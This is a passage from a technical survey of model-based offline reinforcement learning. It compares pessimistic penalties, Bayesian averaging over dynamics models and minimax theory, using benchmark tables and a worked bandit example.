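$$\beta\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{rollouts}}[Q] - \mathbb{E}_{D}[Q]\Big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{mix}}\big[(Q - y)^2\big].$$

$y$ is the usual bootstrapped target, and the last term averages over a mixture of recorded pairs (a fraction $f$) and imagined ones (the remaining $1-f$). They prove that the learned values are a lower bound on the true ones, and that under some conditions this bound is tighter than the one from CQL, the model-free method they extend.

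The loss contains a penalty in disguise. Suppose a table stores each value separately and the current policy generates all the rollouts. Write $\rho$ for a pair's share of the rollouts and $d^{D}$ for its share of the data. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$Q = y - \beta\, \frac{\rho - d^{D}}{f d^{D} + (1-f)\rho}.$$

The penalty depends on the ratio $\rho/d^{D}$, much like the concentrability coefficient. It is zero when a state-action pair is equally frequent under the policy and in the data, and it becomes a bonus when the pair is more frequent in the data. But it never exceeds $\beta/(1-f)$, however rare the pair is in the data.

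Because of this ceiling, the penalty for thin coverage is close to the penalty for almost none. In the running example with $f = 0.5$, the penalty is $0.10\beta$ for a policy that always takes A, $1.67\beta$ for one that always takes B, and $1.99\beta$ for one that always takes C. B's penalty is almost as large as C's, although B has 25 times as many records. Of these three policies, C has the highest penalized value if $\beta$ is below about 0.13 and A has the highest above that, so B never ranks first. COMBO changes its policy gradually and can mix actions, so it wouldn't follow this calculation exactly, but the example shows that an algorithm can miss a large difference in evidence when it compares frequencies instead of counting records.

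### Scores up to 2026

Recent algorithms mostly keep MOPO's structure and change how they measure uncertainty or train the model. SUMO bases its penalty on the distance to the nearest neighbours in the data. VIPO trains the dynamics model with an extra term that makes the recorded policy's value the same in the model as in the data. Fang and colleagues' algorithm, MC-ETM, replaces the usual network with an energy-based model, which takes a state, an action and a possible next state and outputs a number, the energy, that is lower for more plausible transitions. To predict, the algorithm searches for a next state with low energy. If even the best candidate has high energy, it ends the rollout, as MOReL would. Otherwise, it applies the penalty on value disagreement.

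The table shows D4RL locomotion scores averaged over the three robots. The MC-ETM figures come from Fang and colleagues, and the rest come from Ni and colleagues.

| Algorithm | Random | Medium-replay | Medium | Medium-expert | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMBO | 21.2 | 66.9 | 77.8 | 101.5 | 66.8 |
| RAMBO | 24.4 | 85.8 | 83.5 | 81.8 | 68.9 |
| MOPO | 25.9 | 87.1 | 73.3 | 95.1 | 70.3 |
| MOBILE | 29.7 | 88.5 | 89.6 | 112.0 | 80.0 |
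| MC-ETM | 30.7 | 89.1 | 92.2 | 111.3 | 80.8 |
| SUMO | 31.2 | 88.1 | 94.4 | 112.4 | 81.5 |
| VIPO | 32.0 | 95.1 | 93.6 | 113.6 | 83.6 |

The largest gain is from MOPO to MOBILE, and about two thirds of it comes from two Hopper datasets, where MOPO scored 62.8 and 81.6 and MOBILE scored 106.6 and 112.6. The later gains are small and hard to interpret, because researchers usually tune these methods, as they do RAMBO, on scores from the true environment. The order of the older methods is also unsettled. Yu and colleagues reported that COMBO had the highest score on 9 of the 12 datasets, but it scores below MOPO in this table, perhaps because later researchers tuned MOPO better.

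These scores don't show that penalties beat adversaries in general. ROMI's average of 79.5 is about level with MOBILE's, and ROMBRL did better than MOBILE in the noisy tests. The advantage of penalties over RAMBO is better supported, and part of it may come from finer control over the degree of pessimism. Ni and colleagues added a penalty of varying strength to their own algorithm, NEUBAY, which otherwise averages over plausible models. They scaled the penalty by the average uncertainty in each dataset. The mean locomotion score was 80.1 without a penalty, 80.4 at $\lambda = 0.2$, 73.1 at $\lambda = 1$ and 57.4 at $\lambda = 5$. The score changed gradually over a wide range of $\lambda$, whereas RAMBO's performance collapses suddenly as its own $\lambda$ changes.

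Even when the size of the penalty can be adjusted smoothly, the right size varies from one dataset to another. A suitable penalty raised NEUBAY's score on Hopper's medium dataset from 54.2 to 105.8, but on AntMaze every penalty tried made performance much worse.

### Whether the uncertainty estimates can be trusted

Yu and colleagues built COMBO because they doubted that the penalties in MOPO and MOReL measure the model's error accurately. The theory requires an upper bound on that error at every state-action pair, but the algorithms use a heuristic estimate instead. Yu and colleagues report that such estimates were inaccurate in their tests, especially when the agent had to generalize to behaviour absent from the data.

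The networks in an ensemble share their data and architecture, so they can all make the same mistake. Fang and colleagues trained an ordinary network on a system whose next state jumps when the state or action crosses a boundary. Near the boundary, the network predicted an average of the two outcomes, a state that never occurs. An ensemble of such networks would probably smooth over the jump in much the same way and show little disagreement there.

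Optimization makes the problem worse through the same selection effect that produces model exploitation. A policy that maximizes penalized reward tends to favor state-action pairs where the model is too optimistic and the penalty is too small to offset the error.

Defenders of penalties can reply that a rough uncertainty estimate is often enough, because it only has to separate unfamiliar regions from familiar ones. In a two-armed bandit where the data covered only one arm, Ni and colleagues found that the ensemble's estimated uncertainty was about ten times as large for the unseen arm. On a HalfCheetah dataset, Fang and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.79 between their model's energy and its actual prediction error, so the energy accounts for about 62% of the variation in the error. Their test samples were held-out transitions, some with added noise, so the correlation may be lower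 for the states that a policy seeks out during training.

Removing the penalty gives better evidence that it helps this algorithm a lot, whatever its accuracy at individual pairs. On the medium datasets for the three robots, the full MC-ETM averages 92.2, compared with 85.5 without the rule that ends rollouts early and 63.4 without the penalty.

Fang and colleagues also weaken the assumption that the theory needs. Their penalty has to bound the error only where the energy is low, meaning close to the data. Everywhere else the algorithm ends the rollout and doesn't rely on the penalty. Their bound on the loss has a term for the penalties that the optimal policy collects near the data, plus

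$$\frac{2 R_{\max}}{1-\gamma} \Pr\big(\text{the optimal policy ever leaves the low-energy region}\big),$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. This is a more believable assumption than a valid bound at every pair, but if the optimal policy is likely to leave the region, the guarantee says almost nothing. Ending a rollout is also pessimistic only if the agent would otherwise have gone on to earn positive rewards. In a task where most rewards are negative, an early end would be attractive, which is why MOReL adds a large negative reward.

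The worst-case view has the same difficulty. CPPO needs a model class that contains the true model and a budget of the right size, and nobody can verify either for neural networks. COMBO and RAMBO don't need an explicit uncertainty estimate, but they have the two lowest averages in the table. They are also among its oldest entries, so the other methods' higher averages may come as much from several years of tuning and better models as from their penalties.

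## Averaging over the plausible models

An alternative to pessimism is to weight each plausible model by its probability given the data and maximize the average return. Proponents of averaging object that a worst case depends only on the least favourable model in the set, so a policy gets the same score whether that model has a 40% or a 0.1% chance of being right. They also object that planning for the worst model and penalizing uncertainty both rule out doubtful actions before deployment, so the agent never finds out whether those actions were good. NEUBAY, a 2026 algorithm that uses averaging, comes within four points of the best pessimistic method on D4RL locomotion. It does well on data from poor policies but falls far behind on maze navigation.

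### The Bayesian objective

The agent starts from a prior $P_0(T)$, which gives every model a probability before any data arrive. Bayes' rule then raises the probability of models that predicted the recorded transitions well:

$$P(T \mid D) \;\propto\; P_0(T) \prod_{i=1}^{N} T(s'_i \mid s_i, a_i).$$

The Bayesian objective is the expected return under this posterior distribution,

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{T \sim P(\cdot \mid D)}\big[J_T(\pi)\big].$$

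An average is never below the minimum, so this objective values every policy at or above its worst-case return over the same models.

With a good prior, averaging also corrects for lucky results without any added pessimism. In the earlier example, ten actions each succeed half the time, and the data contain four tries of each. An agent that knows such actions usually succeed about half the time will attribute three successes in four tries mostly to luck. More generally, if the prior matches how environments arise, the posterior mean of the chosen action is on average neither too high nor too low, however many actions the agent compared. Overestimation then comes from a wrong prior or a poor approximation of the posterior.

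In the running example, the agent's choice depends on the prior. A flat prior treats every mean reward between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which has the same effect as adding one success and one failure to each action's record. The posterior means are then 0.50 for A, 0.60 for B and 0.67 for C, so an agent that must choose one action picks C, although there is about a 34% chance that C's true mean is below 0.60. If experience with similar actions instead justifies adding ten successes and ten failures to each record, the posterior means become 0.50, 0.58 and 0.54, and the agent picks B.

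### Why the best policy needs a memory

In a known MDP, the agent needs only the current state to choose well. If the agent doesn't know which model is true, earlier rewards and transitions matter too, because they are evidence about the model. The policy that maximizes the Bayesian objective therefore generally depends on the whole history. A robot with unknown joint friction, for example, could estimate the friction from its first few steps and adjust its gait.

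Ghosh and colleagues brought this idea to offline reinforcement learning in 2022 under the name epistemic POMDP. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a decision problem in which the agent sees only part of the state. As Ni and colleagues describe it, the full state consists of the ordinary state, which the agent sees, and the identity of the true model, which it doesn't. The model comes from the posterior at the start of an episode and stays the same until the end.

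In the running example, suppose the agent has 100 decisions to make after deployment. Under the flat prior, always choosing C gives an expected average reward of 0.667. The agent does better if it tries C ten times, keeps it if at least six tries succeed, and otherwise returns to B. This rule gives an expected average reward of about 0.696, and the agent returns to B about 29% of the time. If B's true mean is 0.60, choosing B every time gives 60 expected successes. The adaptive rule gives about 4 fewer than that if C's true mean is 0.25, and about 14 more if it is 0.75.

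A worst-case planner with separate intervals for the three actions would not use this rule. In its least favourable model, C yields 0.25, which is less than B yields, so the planner chooses B throughout and would do so even if it had a memory.

### Sampling one model at a time

Averaging exactly over all possible neural-network models is infeasible, so algorithms sample from the posterior. Uehara and Sun proposed one such method, PS-PO, alongside CPPO. PS-PO repeatedly draws a model from the posterior and improves the policy by one small step inside that model. It needs no penalty or adversary, but its guarantee is weaker than CPPO's because it holds on average over environments drawn from the prior, while CPPO's holds for any environment in the model class.

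According to Ni and colleagues, Uehara and Sun interpret the result as "implicit pessimism". The idea is that a policy gains little from exploiting an error that only a few models contain. If one model in 100 wrongly predicts a return of 100 for some shortcut and the rest predict 0, the average predicted return is 1. Averaging doesn't protect against an error that all the models share. Ni and colleagues also point out that the analysis of PS-PO covers only memoryless policies, which can't adapt as the epistemic POMDP requires.

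How long the agent keeps a sampled model also matters. Lin and colleagues' algorithm, PSPO, mainly uses an objective that draws a new model at every step, although they say it also works with one model per episode. Drawing a new model at every step amounts to planning in a single blended model. Suppose an action either always works or never works, with equal probability. The probability that it works twice in a row is one half, but in the blended model it is one quarter. Remembering past outcomes also doesn't help the agent in the blended model, because the outcome of one step carries no information about the next.

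After fitting an ensemble of models, PSPO weights them in an unusual way, by comparing the critic's value for a state-action pair with the value that each model implies through the Bellman equation. A model's weight is proportional to $P_0(T)\,e^{-\beta \mathcal{F}(T)}$, where $\mathcal{F}(T)$ is the average squared difference between the two values. This step doesn't use the recorded next states, although they shaped the models during fitting. The weights therefore favour models whose implied values match the critic's more closely, even when the critic is wrong. If the critic overrates an action, models that predict good outcomes for it gain weight. To limit the effect of such errors, Lin and colleagues penalize departures from a reference policy and cap each policy update. They call the method pessimism-free because it doesn't penalize uncertainty, but restricting the policy has some of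 the same effect.

Ghosh and colleagues' algorithm, APE-V, also departs from the objective that motivated it. Ni and colleagues explain that it replaces the posterior over models with an ensemble of Q-functions that take the agent's current belief as an input. It trains each Q-function with SAC-N, which reintroduces pessimism. On the 11 D4RL locomotion datasets for which scores are available, APE-V has an average score of 72.7, compared with 82.5 for NEUBAY.

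### A bandit with one unseen arm

Ni and colleagues first tested the value of adaptation on the two-armed bandit mentioned earlier, a problem with one state and repeated choices between two actions, called arms. The dataset contained 1,000 pulls of an arm that pays 1 with probability 0.5, and no pulls of the other arm. They fitted an ensemble of reward models, whose predictions for the unseen arm fell both above and below 0.5. They trained agents with and without an uncertainty penalty and gave each 100 pulls per test episode. Across the tests, the unseen arm's true probability of paying ranged from 0.01 to 0.99.

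With a large enough penalty, the agent always chose the familiar arm and averaged about 0.5 in every case. The agent without a penalty tried the unseen arm briefly and then settled on the better arm. It did slightly worse than the penalized agent when the unseen arm was worse, and much better when the unseen arm was far better.

Because the data contained no information about the unseen arm, the spread of predictions for it came from the networks' random initialization. That spread happened to be a reasonable prior in this test. It would be a worse one if the data came from an expert, who usually has a reason for avoiding an action. When the data come from a poor policy, an action's absence is not a sign that the action is bad, which is one reason to expect averaging to do best on such data.

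### Long rollouts in place of a penalty

NEUBAY extends this approach to environments with many states:

1. It trains 128 dynamics models by maximum likelihood and keeps the 100 that predict best on held-out data.
2. It picks a recorded history, draws one of the 100 models, and generates a rollout from the end of that history. The model stays the same for the whole rollout, so early outcomes carry information about later ones.
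3. It cuts the rollout when the ensemble's disagreement exceeds the highest level found anywhere in the dataset, or when the episode ends.
4. It trains a policy and a critic, both with a memory of the history, on a mixture of recorded and imagined steps.

Unlike MOReL, NEUBAY attaches no bad outcome to the cut. The agent bootstraps from the last state as usual, so an overestimate there can still do harm, and the length of the rollout determines how much. After $H$ imagined steps, the training target is

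$$\sum_{j=0}^{H-1} \gamma^{j}\, \hat{r}_{t+j+1} + \gamma^{H}\, \hat{Q}(\hat{h}_{t+H}, \hat{a}_{t+H}),$$

where $\hat{h}$ is the history including the imagined steps. Any error in the final estimate shrinks by the factor $\gamma^H$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, an overestimate of 50 at the end of the rollout has the following effect at the start.

| Rollout length | Share of the error that remains | Effect of an overestimate of 50 |
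|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 95% | 48 |
| 64 steps | 53% | 26 |
| 256 steps | 8% | 3.8 |
| 512 steps | 0.6% | 0.3 |

A long rollout replaces more of the critic's value estimates with rewards predicted by the model. This helps only if the predicted rewards are more accurate than those estimates, and prediction errors normally accumulate over hundreds of steps. NEUBAY therefore rescales the features inside each network to a fixed length (layer normalization), which limits how far a single predicted step can move the state. On HalfCheetah's medium-expert dataset, predicted states diverged after about ten steps without layer normalization and stayed bounded with it.

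The experiments support the case for long rollouts. In 21 of the 23 tasks with 1,000-step episodes, the 75th percentile of rollout length was between 64 and 512 steps. When Ni and colleagues cut rollouts at the 90th percentile of disagreement, most lasted about ten steps or fewer. Value estimates then far exceeded actual returns, and the score fell to 5 or below on 16 datasets.

The next table shows how other changes affect the average score. The last two columns leave out datasets on which NEUBAY scores about zero. Adroit is a set of manipulation tasks for a simulated robotic arm, such as hammering a nail.

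| Version | D4RL locomotion (12) | NeoRL (9) | Adroit (3) | AntMaze (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full NEUBAY | 80.1 | 64.7 | 42.2 | 43.2 |
| Rollouts cut at the 99th percentile | 45.1 | 36.3 | 16.0 | 38.4 |
| 5 models instead of 100 | 65.9 | 59.8 | 32.6 | 28.8 |
| No memory | 75.8 | 66.8 | 36.4 | 1.3 |
| Penalty with $\lambda = 1$ | 73.1 | 58.3 | 38.1 | 4.2 |

Removing the memory lowers NEUBAY's score by only about four points on D4RL locomotion and slightly raises it on NeoRL. Most of its performance on these tasks seems to come from long rollouts and a large ensemble, and much less from the ability to adapt after deployment, which is the main philosophical argument for the Bayesian objective. On AntMaze, however, the agent without a memory fails almost completely.

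### Where averaging wins and loses

Pessimistic methods still have the higher averages on all four benchmarks.

| Benchmark | NEUBAY | Best pessimistic model-based method |
|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion, 12 datasets | 80.1 | 83.6 (VIPO) |
| NeoRL, 9 datasets | 64.7 | 73.3 (VIPO) |
| Adroit, 6 datasets | 21.1 | 28.1 (MoMo) |
| AntMaze, 6 datasets | 28.8 | 64.9 (LEQ) |

NEUBAY has the best mean score on 7 of the 33 datasets, and three of these leads are statistically significant. The largest leads include those on Walker2D's medium dataset, where it raised the best score from 95.5 to 106.4, and on a hammering dataset, where it raised the best score from 5.0 to 14.4. The smallest lead is 0.1 points. Ni and colleagues used the true environment to tune two of NEUBAY's settings for each dataset, and most of its competitors also rely on the true environment for their results.

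They also grouped the datasets by coverage and by the quality of the recorded behaviour, and counted how often NEUBAY's score was not significantly below the best score. It met this standard on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets, 5 of 7 medium-quality datasets with moderate coverage, and only 3 of 15 medium-quality datasets with narrow coverage. Noisy results make the standard easier to meet. For example, on Hopper's random dataset, NEUBAY averaged 24.5 with a standard deviation of 28.5, which is not significantly below the best score of 33.4.

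The weakness on narrow data could arise because the ensemble approximates the posterior poorly. With narrow coverage, the agent's imagined rollouts depend mostly on how the networks extrapolate, and even 100 networks may share the same errors. Ni and colleagues name posterior modelling as a possible cause. In AntMaze, frequent contacts also make the dynamics hard to predict, and the agent gets a reward only at the goal.

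Missing pessimism does not seem to be the whole problem, since adding a penalty produced no real gain in the locomotion average in the earlier comparison of penalty strengths. On AntMaze, even $\lambda = 0.04$ lowers the average from 43.2 to 5.0. Heavy penalties also significantly reduce performance on six of eight low-quality datasets, as the bandit experiment would suggest.

On some datasets, however, the right penalty helps a lot. It adds about 52 points on Hopper's medium dataset, which alone would raise NEUBAY's locomotion average to about 84, slightly above VIPO's. It also raises the score from 24.5 to 48.2 on Hopper's random dataset and from 20.8 to 35.9 on an Adroit pen-twirling dataset, but each of the three datasets needs a different $\lambda$. An agent with only a fixed dataset would have to know in advance when to be pessimistic, and these experiments give no reliable rule for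 that.

### What the coverage theorem proves

Ni and colleagues also compare the two approaches in theory. Let $e(T)$ be a model's average squared error on the data, and $f(T)$ its average squared error on the state-action pairs that a policy visits when that model governs the environment. They measure coverage by two ratios:

$$C_{\text{robust}} = \sup_{T} \frac{f(T)}{e(T)}, \qquad C_{\text{Bayes}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{T \sim P(\cdot \mid D)}[f(T)]}{\mathbb{E}_{T \sim P(\cdot \mid D)}[e(T)]}.$$

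The Bayesian ratio is never larger than the robust ratio, and it can be finite when the robust ratio is infinite. Suppose one model has a posterior probability of 90% and a squared error of 0.01 everywhere. Another has a posterior probability of 10%, no error on the data, and a squared error of 0.25 along the policy's path. The second model makes the robust ratio infinite, but the Bayesian ratio is $0.034/0.009$, or about 3.8.

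Their theorem says that there are datasets, sets of models and posteriors for which, with some positive probability, the Bayes-optimal policy beats the worst-case policy by at least an amount proportional to

$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(|\mathcal{M}|/\delta_0)}{n}}\left(\sqrt{C_{\text{robust}}} - \sqrt{C_{\text{Bayes}}}\right).$$

Here $C_{\text{robust}}$ is the value for the worst-case policy, and $C_{\text{Bayes}}$ is the larger of the values for the truly optimal policy and the Bayes-optimal policy. The advantage grows when data are scarce or the robust ratio is large.

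The theorem shows only that such cases exist, not that they are common. The proof constructs a two-armed bandit in which the rarely recorded arm may be slightly better or slightly worse than the familiar one, and then assumes it is better. If it were worse, always choosing the familiar arm would be optimal, and no Bayesian agent could beat the worst-case planner. The proof's lower bound on the worst-case policy's loss also applies to every memoryless policy computed from the same data, so it doesn't show that pessimism causes the loss.

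Unlike CPPO's guarantee, the Bayesian upper bound also requires reasonable coverage of the policy the agent ends up choosing, which nobody knows in advance.

### Between the average and the worst case

An agent can also use the posterior and still be cautious. One option is a percentile criterion, which maximizes the return that a policy reaches with a chosen probability $1-\delta$:

$$\max_{\pi,\, y}\; y \quad \text{subject to} \quad P\big(J_T(\pi) \ge y \mid D\big) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

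With $\delta = 0.05$, this ranks policies by the 5th percentile of their return across the posterior. A tail average, also called conditional value at risk (CVaR), is the mean return over the worst fraction of models, so it also reflects how low the returns in those models are. The flat prior in the running example gives the following values for committing to one action.

| Criterion | A | B | C | Choice |
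|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all models | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.67 | C |
| Average over the worst 80% | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.61 | C |
| Average over the worst half | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.52 | B |
| Average over the worst 10% | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.33 | B |
| 5th percentile | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.34 | B |

Guo, Shao and Geng (2022), in *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism-Modulated Dynamics Belief*, explain why worst-case planning is an imperfect way to optimize a percentile. If a set contains the true model with 90% probability, the worst-case return is a lower bound that holds at least 90% of the time, but it may hold much more often. For example, a central 90% interval for C leaves out the best 5% of values as well as the worst 5%, so planning for its lower end targets the 5th percentile instead of the 10th. To target the intended percentile, the set would have to change with the policy.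 They also object that a percentile depends on a single model, so two policies can have the same return under that model and very different returns under others.

Their algorithm, PMDB, spreads the attention over a range of models. At each imagined step it draws $N$ candidate models from the posterior, ranks them by the average value of the next states they predict, and continues with the $k$-th lowest. They prove that this is the same as ordinary planning under a reweighted posterior. If a model stands at quantile $u$ in the ranking, its weight is proportional to

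$$u^{k-1}(1-u)^{N-k}.$$

With $N = 10$ and $k = 2$, the weight peaks at the 11th percentile, and the median model gets less than 5% of the peak weight. Setting $N = k = 1$ gives plain averaging, and keeping $k = 1$ while $N$ grows approaches the worst case. MORAL also picks the second-lowest of ten candidates, but it ranks individual next states, so it is pessimistic about randomness as well as missing data. PMDB's ranking leaves an action's value unchanged if all models predict the same fair gamble for it.

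In *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief*, Lin, Wang and Zheng (2026) replace the choice of a single model with a weighted average over several. Their method, PhyB, draws ten models, keeps the five with the lowest values $q_i$, and weights them in proportion to $e^{-q_i/\lambda}$. A large $\lambda$ gives a plain average of the five, and a small $\lambda$ puts nearly all the weight on the worst model. When they picked a single model from the five instead, scores fell on all 12 datasets.

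PhyB averaged 91.0 over 18 D4RL locomotion datasets, compared with 88.2 for PMDB and 68.0 for RAMBO. On the 12 datasets that most other comparisons use, PhyB averaged 81.7 and PMDB 79.9, close to NEUBAY's 80.1. PhyB and PMDB, the two intermediate methods, were not tuned separately for each dataset, so their scores are more convincing evidence of what an agent could achieve offline.

However, the theory behind PhyB doesn't cover the version that produced these scores. The proof that its value estimates converge requires $\lambda$ to exceed $\gamma/(2(1-\gamma))$ times the largest disagreement between models about the value of the next state. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the standard setting of $\lambda = 0.33$ meets this requirement only if the models never disagree by more than about 0.007.

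PhyB's tests on medium-expert data favour mild pessimism. Keeping all five of five models gave the best score on two of the three robots' datasets and tied for the best on the third within the margin of error, while keeping the lowest five of twelve lowered the score by 7 to 10 points. Lin, Wang and Zheng also conclude, contrary to Ni and colleagues, that low-quality data call for more pessimism. Their evidence is weak, since the changes on the random datasets were at most about 5% and went in both directions. The disagreement might also arise because NEUBAY's agent can try a doubtful action and then abandon it, whereas PhyB's policy has no memory and would repeat a bad choice every time it returned to the same state.

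## Whether worst-case return is the right target

Some researchers have proved that pessimism is optimal, and others have proved that it is no better than optimism by a standard measure. Both results are correct, but the first assumes that the data cover the best policy, while the second allows the best action to be the one with the fewest records. Researchers also disagree about what the worst case should measure. An agent can maximize its worst-case return, maximize its worst-case improvement over an existing policy, or minimize its worst-case shortfall against the best policy it could have chosen. In the running example, these three targets lead to three different actions.

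### What "optimal" means in the proofs

The proofs use a different worst case from the planner's. The planner considers every model that fits its one dataset. A theorist judging the planner's rule considers a family of possible environments, averages the rule's loss over the datasets that each environment could produce, and takes the maximum of these averages. A rule is minimax optimal if no other rule has a lower maximum, usually up to a constant or logarithmic factor, so whether a rule is optimal depends on the family chosen.

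For linear MDPs, Jin and colleagues proved that every algorithm has some environment and dataset for which

$$\mathbb{E}_D\left[\frac{\text{loss against the optimal policy}}{\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\Big[\sqrt{\phi(s_h,a_h)^{\top}\Lambda_h^{-1}\phi(s_h,a_h)}\Big]}\right] \ge c,$$

where $c$ is a constant. The denominator measures how uncertain the data leave the optimal policy's path. Pessimistic value iteration keeps the same ratio below $2\beta$ with high probability, where $\beta$ is proportional to the number of features $d$ times the horizon $H$, up to a logarithm. "Optimal" here means that no algorithm can always push its loss far below the uncertainty on the best path, and that pessimism comes within a factor of about $dH$ of this limit. With 100 features and 20 steps, that factor is already 2,000. Jin and colleagues can reduce $d$ to $\sqrt{d}$ by using separate trajectories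 for each step, which leaves less data per step.

Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, used a family defined by an explicit coverage condition, that the optimal policy's concentrability coefficient, $C^*$, is at most a given number. A value of 1 means that the data come from the optimal policy. Their pessimistic rule subtracts a penalty proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$ from each estimate. The table compares its loss with the lowest worst-case loss that any rule can achieve, omitting constants and logarithms, where $N$ is the number of records and $S$ the number of states.

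| Problem | Pessimistic rule | Best possible |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit, $C^* \ge 2$ | $\sqrt{C^*/N}$ | $\sqrt{C^*/N}$ |
| Bandit, $1 < C^* < 2$ | $\sqrt{C^*/N}$ | Exponentially small in $N$ |
| Contextual bandit | $\sqrt{S(C^*-1)/N} + S/N$ | The same |
| MDP | $\sqrt{\dfrac{SC^*}{(1-\gamma)^5N}}$ | $\sqrt{\dfrac{S(C^*-1)}{(1-\gamma)^3N}} + \dfrac{S}{(1-\gamma)^2N}$ |

A contextual bandit has several states, but the agent's actions don't affect which comes next. It is the only case in the table where pessimism is optimal for every value of $C^*$. In an ordinary bandit with $C^*$ below 2, the best action appears in more than half of the records, so picking the most frequent action works far better than pessimism. Rashidinejad and colleagues proved that no single penalty size gives the best rate at both $C^* = 1.5$ and $C^* = 6$.

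For MDPs, the two bounds imply sample sizes that differ by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 10,000 at $\gamma = 0.99$. Rashidinejad and colleagues expected that a penalty based on the variance of the next state's value would remove this factor. Gen Li, Laixi Shi and colleagues confirmed this in 2022. Their pessimistic algorithm comes within $\epsilon$ of the optimal policy with about $SC^*/((1-\gamma)^3\epsilon^2)$ records, which is the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors.

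The greedy rule, which picks the action with the highest average reward in the data, does badly in this family. For any dataset size of 500 or more, there is a bandit in which the best action makes up about 91% of the data and the greedy rule still loses at least 0.29 on average. Such a bandit can have many poor actions with very few records each, and one of them is likely to have a high average by chance.

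However, a limit on $C^*$ is also an assumption about which action is best. In the running example, $C^*$ is 1.1 if A is the best action, 11 if B is, and 276 if C is. Limiting $C^*$ to at most 11 assumes that C is not the best action, so a rule loses no return by never picking C.

### When greedy and optimistic rules do as well

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, dropped that assumption. They fixed the number of records $n_i$ for each of $k$ actions and allowed any of the actions to be the best. They then studied all rules that pick the action with the highest value of

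$$\hat{\mu}_i + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n_i}},$$

where $\hat{\mu}_i$ is the action's average reward. A negative $\alpha$ makes the rule pessimistic, zero makes it greedy, and a positive $\alpha$ makes it optimistic. They measured each rule by its regret, the expected difference between the best action's true mean and the chosen action's true mean.

No rule can guarantee a regret below a constant times $1/\sqrt{n_{\min}}$, where $n_{\min}$ is the smallest of the counts. Xiao and colleagues proved that every rule with $\alpha$ between $-\sqrt{2\ln(k/\delta)}$ and $+\sqrt{2\ln(k/\delta)}$ has a regret of at most

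$$12\sqrt{\frac{\ln(k/\delta)}{n_{\min}}},$$

where $\delta$ is a small number that depends on $k$ and $n_{\min}$. Pessimistic, greedy and optimistic rules are therefore all minimax optimal up to a logarithmic factor. The least recorded action determines the result. It might be excellent, in which case a pessimist misses it, or poor, in which case an optimist picks it, and the two mistakes can be about equally costly.

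The upper bound is loose. With three actions, it falls below 1, the largest possible regret, only when every action has at least 267 records. It gives no guarantee for the running example, where action C has four records.

The rules can still perform very differently on a particular problem. Pessimism does well if the data contain many records of at least one good action. Optimism needs many records of every action worse than some good action, because a bad action with few records can look promising. The greedy rule's bound is small only when both conditions hold.

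Xiao and colleagues compared pessimism and optimism in simulated bandits with 100 actions. Pessimism did best when the data came mostly from the best action, or from the tenth best, with a few records of all the others. Optimism did best when the data rarely included the best action, or rarely included any of the top ten, and covered the rest evenly.

The conditions that favor optimism are harder to meet. Suppose 5 of 10 actions, chosen at random, have plenty of records. The pessimistic rule then has a lower regret bound than the optimistic one in at least 251 of the 252 possible cases. The only possible exception is when the well-recorded actions are the five worst. Simulations of the actual regret agreed with these bounds. With two actions, each rule was best on half of the problems, but pessimism came to be best on nearly all of them as the number of actions grew.

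This is a good argument for pessimism as a default, but it assumes that an action's quality doesn't affect how often it appears in the data. The case for pessimism is stronger when a competent decision-maker collected the data, because good actions then appear more often, and weaker when a poor one did. In the bandit behind NEUBAY's coverage theorem, the better arm is rarely recorded, and the same may be true of good actions in some of the low-quality datasets on which NEUBAY did relatively well.

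### No rule is best on every problem

Since the minimax criterion doesn't distinguish between the rules, Xiao and colleagues tried a stricter one. For each problem, their benchmark was the lowest regret achieved by any rule that is minimax optimal up to a constant. They found that in bandits with two actions and normally distributed rewards, no single rule stays within a constant factor of this benchmark on every problem.

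The proof uses rules that lean towards one action and pick the other only if its average is higher by a set margin. A rule that leans towards the first action very rarely chooses wrongly when that action is better, and a rule that leans towards the second does equally well when the two actions are swapped, but no single rule can lean both ways. If the margin is $1/\sqrt{n_{\min}}$, every rule has regret at least 15 times the benchmark on some problem when $n_{\min} = 100$, and at least 189 times when $n_{\min} = 400$.

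Xiao and colleagues describe the regret as arbitrarily larger, but they are referring to a ratio of two regrets, and both can be tiny. In the two problems they construct, the greedy rule's regret is below one millionth when $n_{\min} = 100$. The theorem rules out a universally best rule, but it doesn't show that the choice of rule matters much in those problems. The simulations are better evidence that it can matter.

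### A criterion that favours pessimism

Xiao and colleagues then looked for a criterion under which pessimism does better than the greedy and optimistic rules. They divided the regret on each problem by the difficulty of estimating the best action's value when the best action is already known. This difficulty is lower when the best action has more records. The pessimistic rule's weighted regret never exceeds a constant times $\sqrt{\ln n}$, where $n$ is the total number of records. The weighted regret of the greedy and optimistic rules grows faster than $\sqrt{\ln n}$ on some sequences of datasets.

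The reason is the argument behind CPPO's guarantee. If every interval contains its true mean, the pessimistic rule's loss here is at most twice the half-width of the best action's interval. Xiao and colleagues credit a version of this bound to Buckman and colleagues (2020), though they believe it was already common knowledge.

The half-widths of the intervals in the running example can serve as a proxy for the difficulty of estimation. They are 0.032 for A, 0.10 for B and 0.50 for C. An agent that picks B can lose 0.032 if A turns out to be best, which is one of A's half-widths, and 0.50 if C does, which is one of C's. An agent that picks A can lose 0.232 to B, or 2.3 of B's half-widths. An agent that picks C can lose 0.282 to A, or 8.9 of A's half-widths. B is therefore the best choice under the weighted criterion, and it also has the highest worst-case return.

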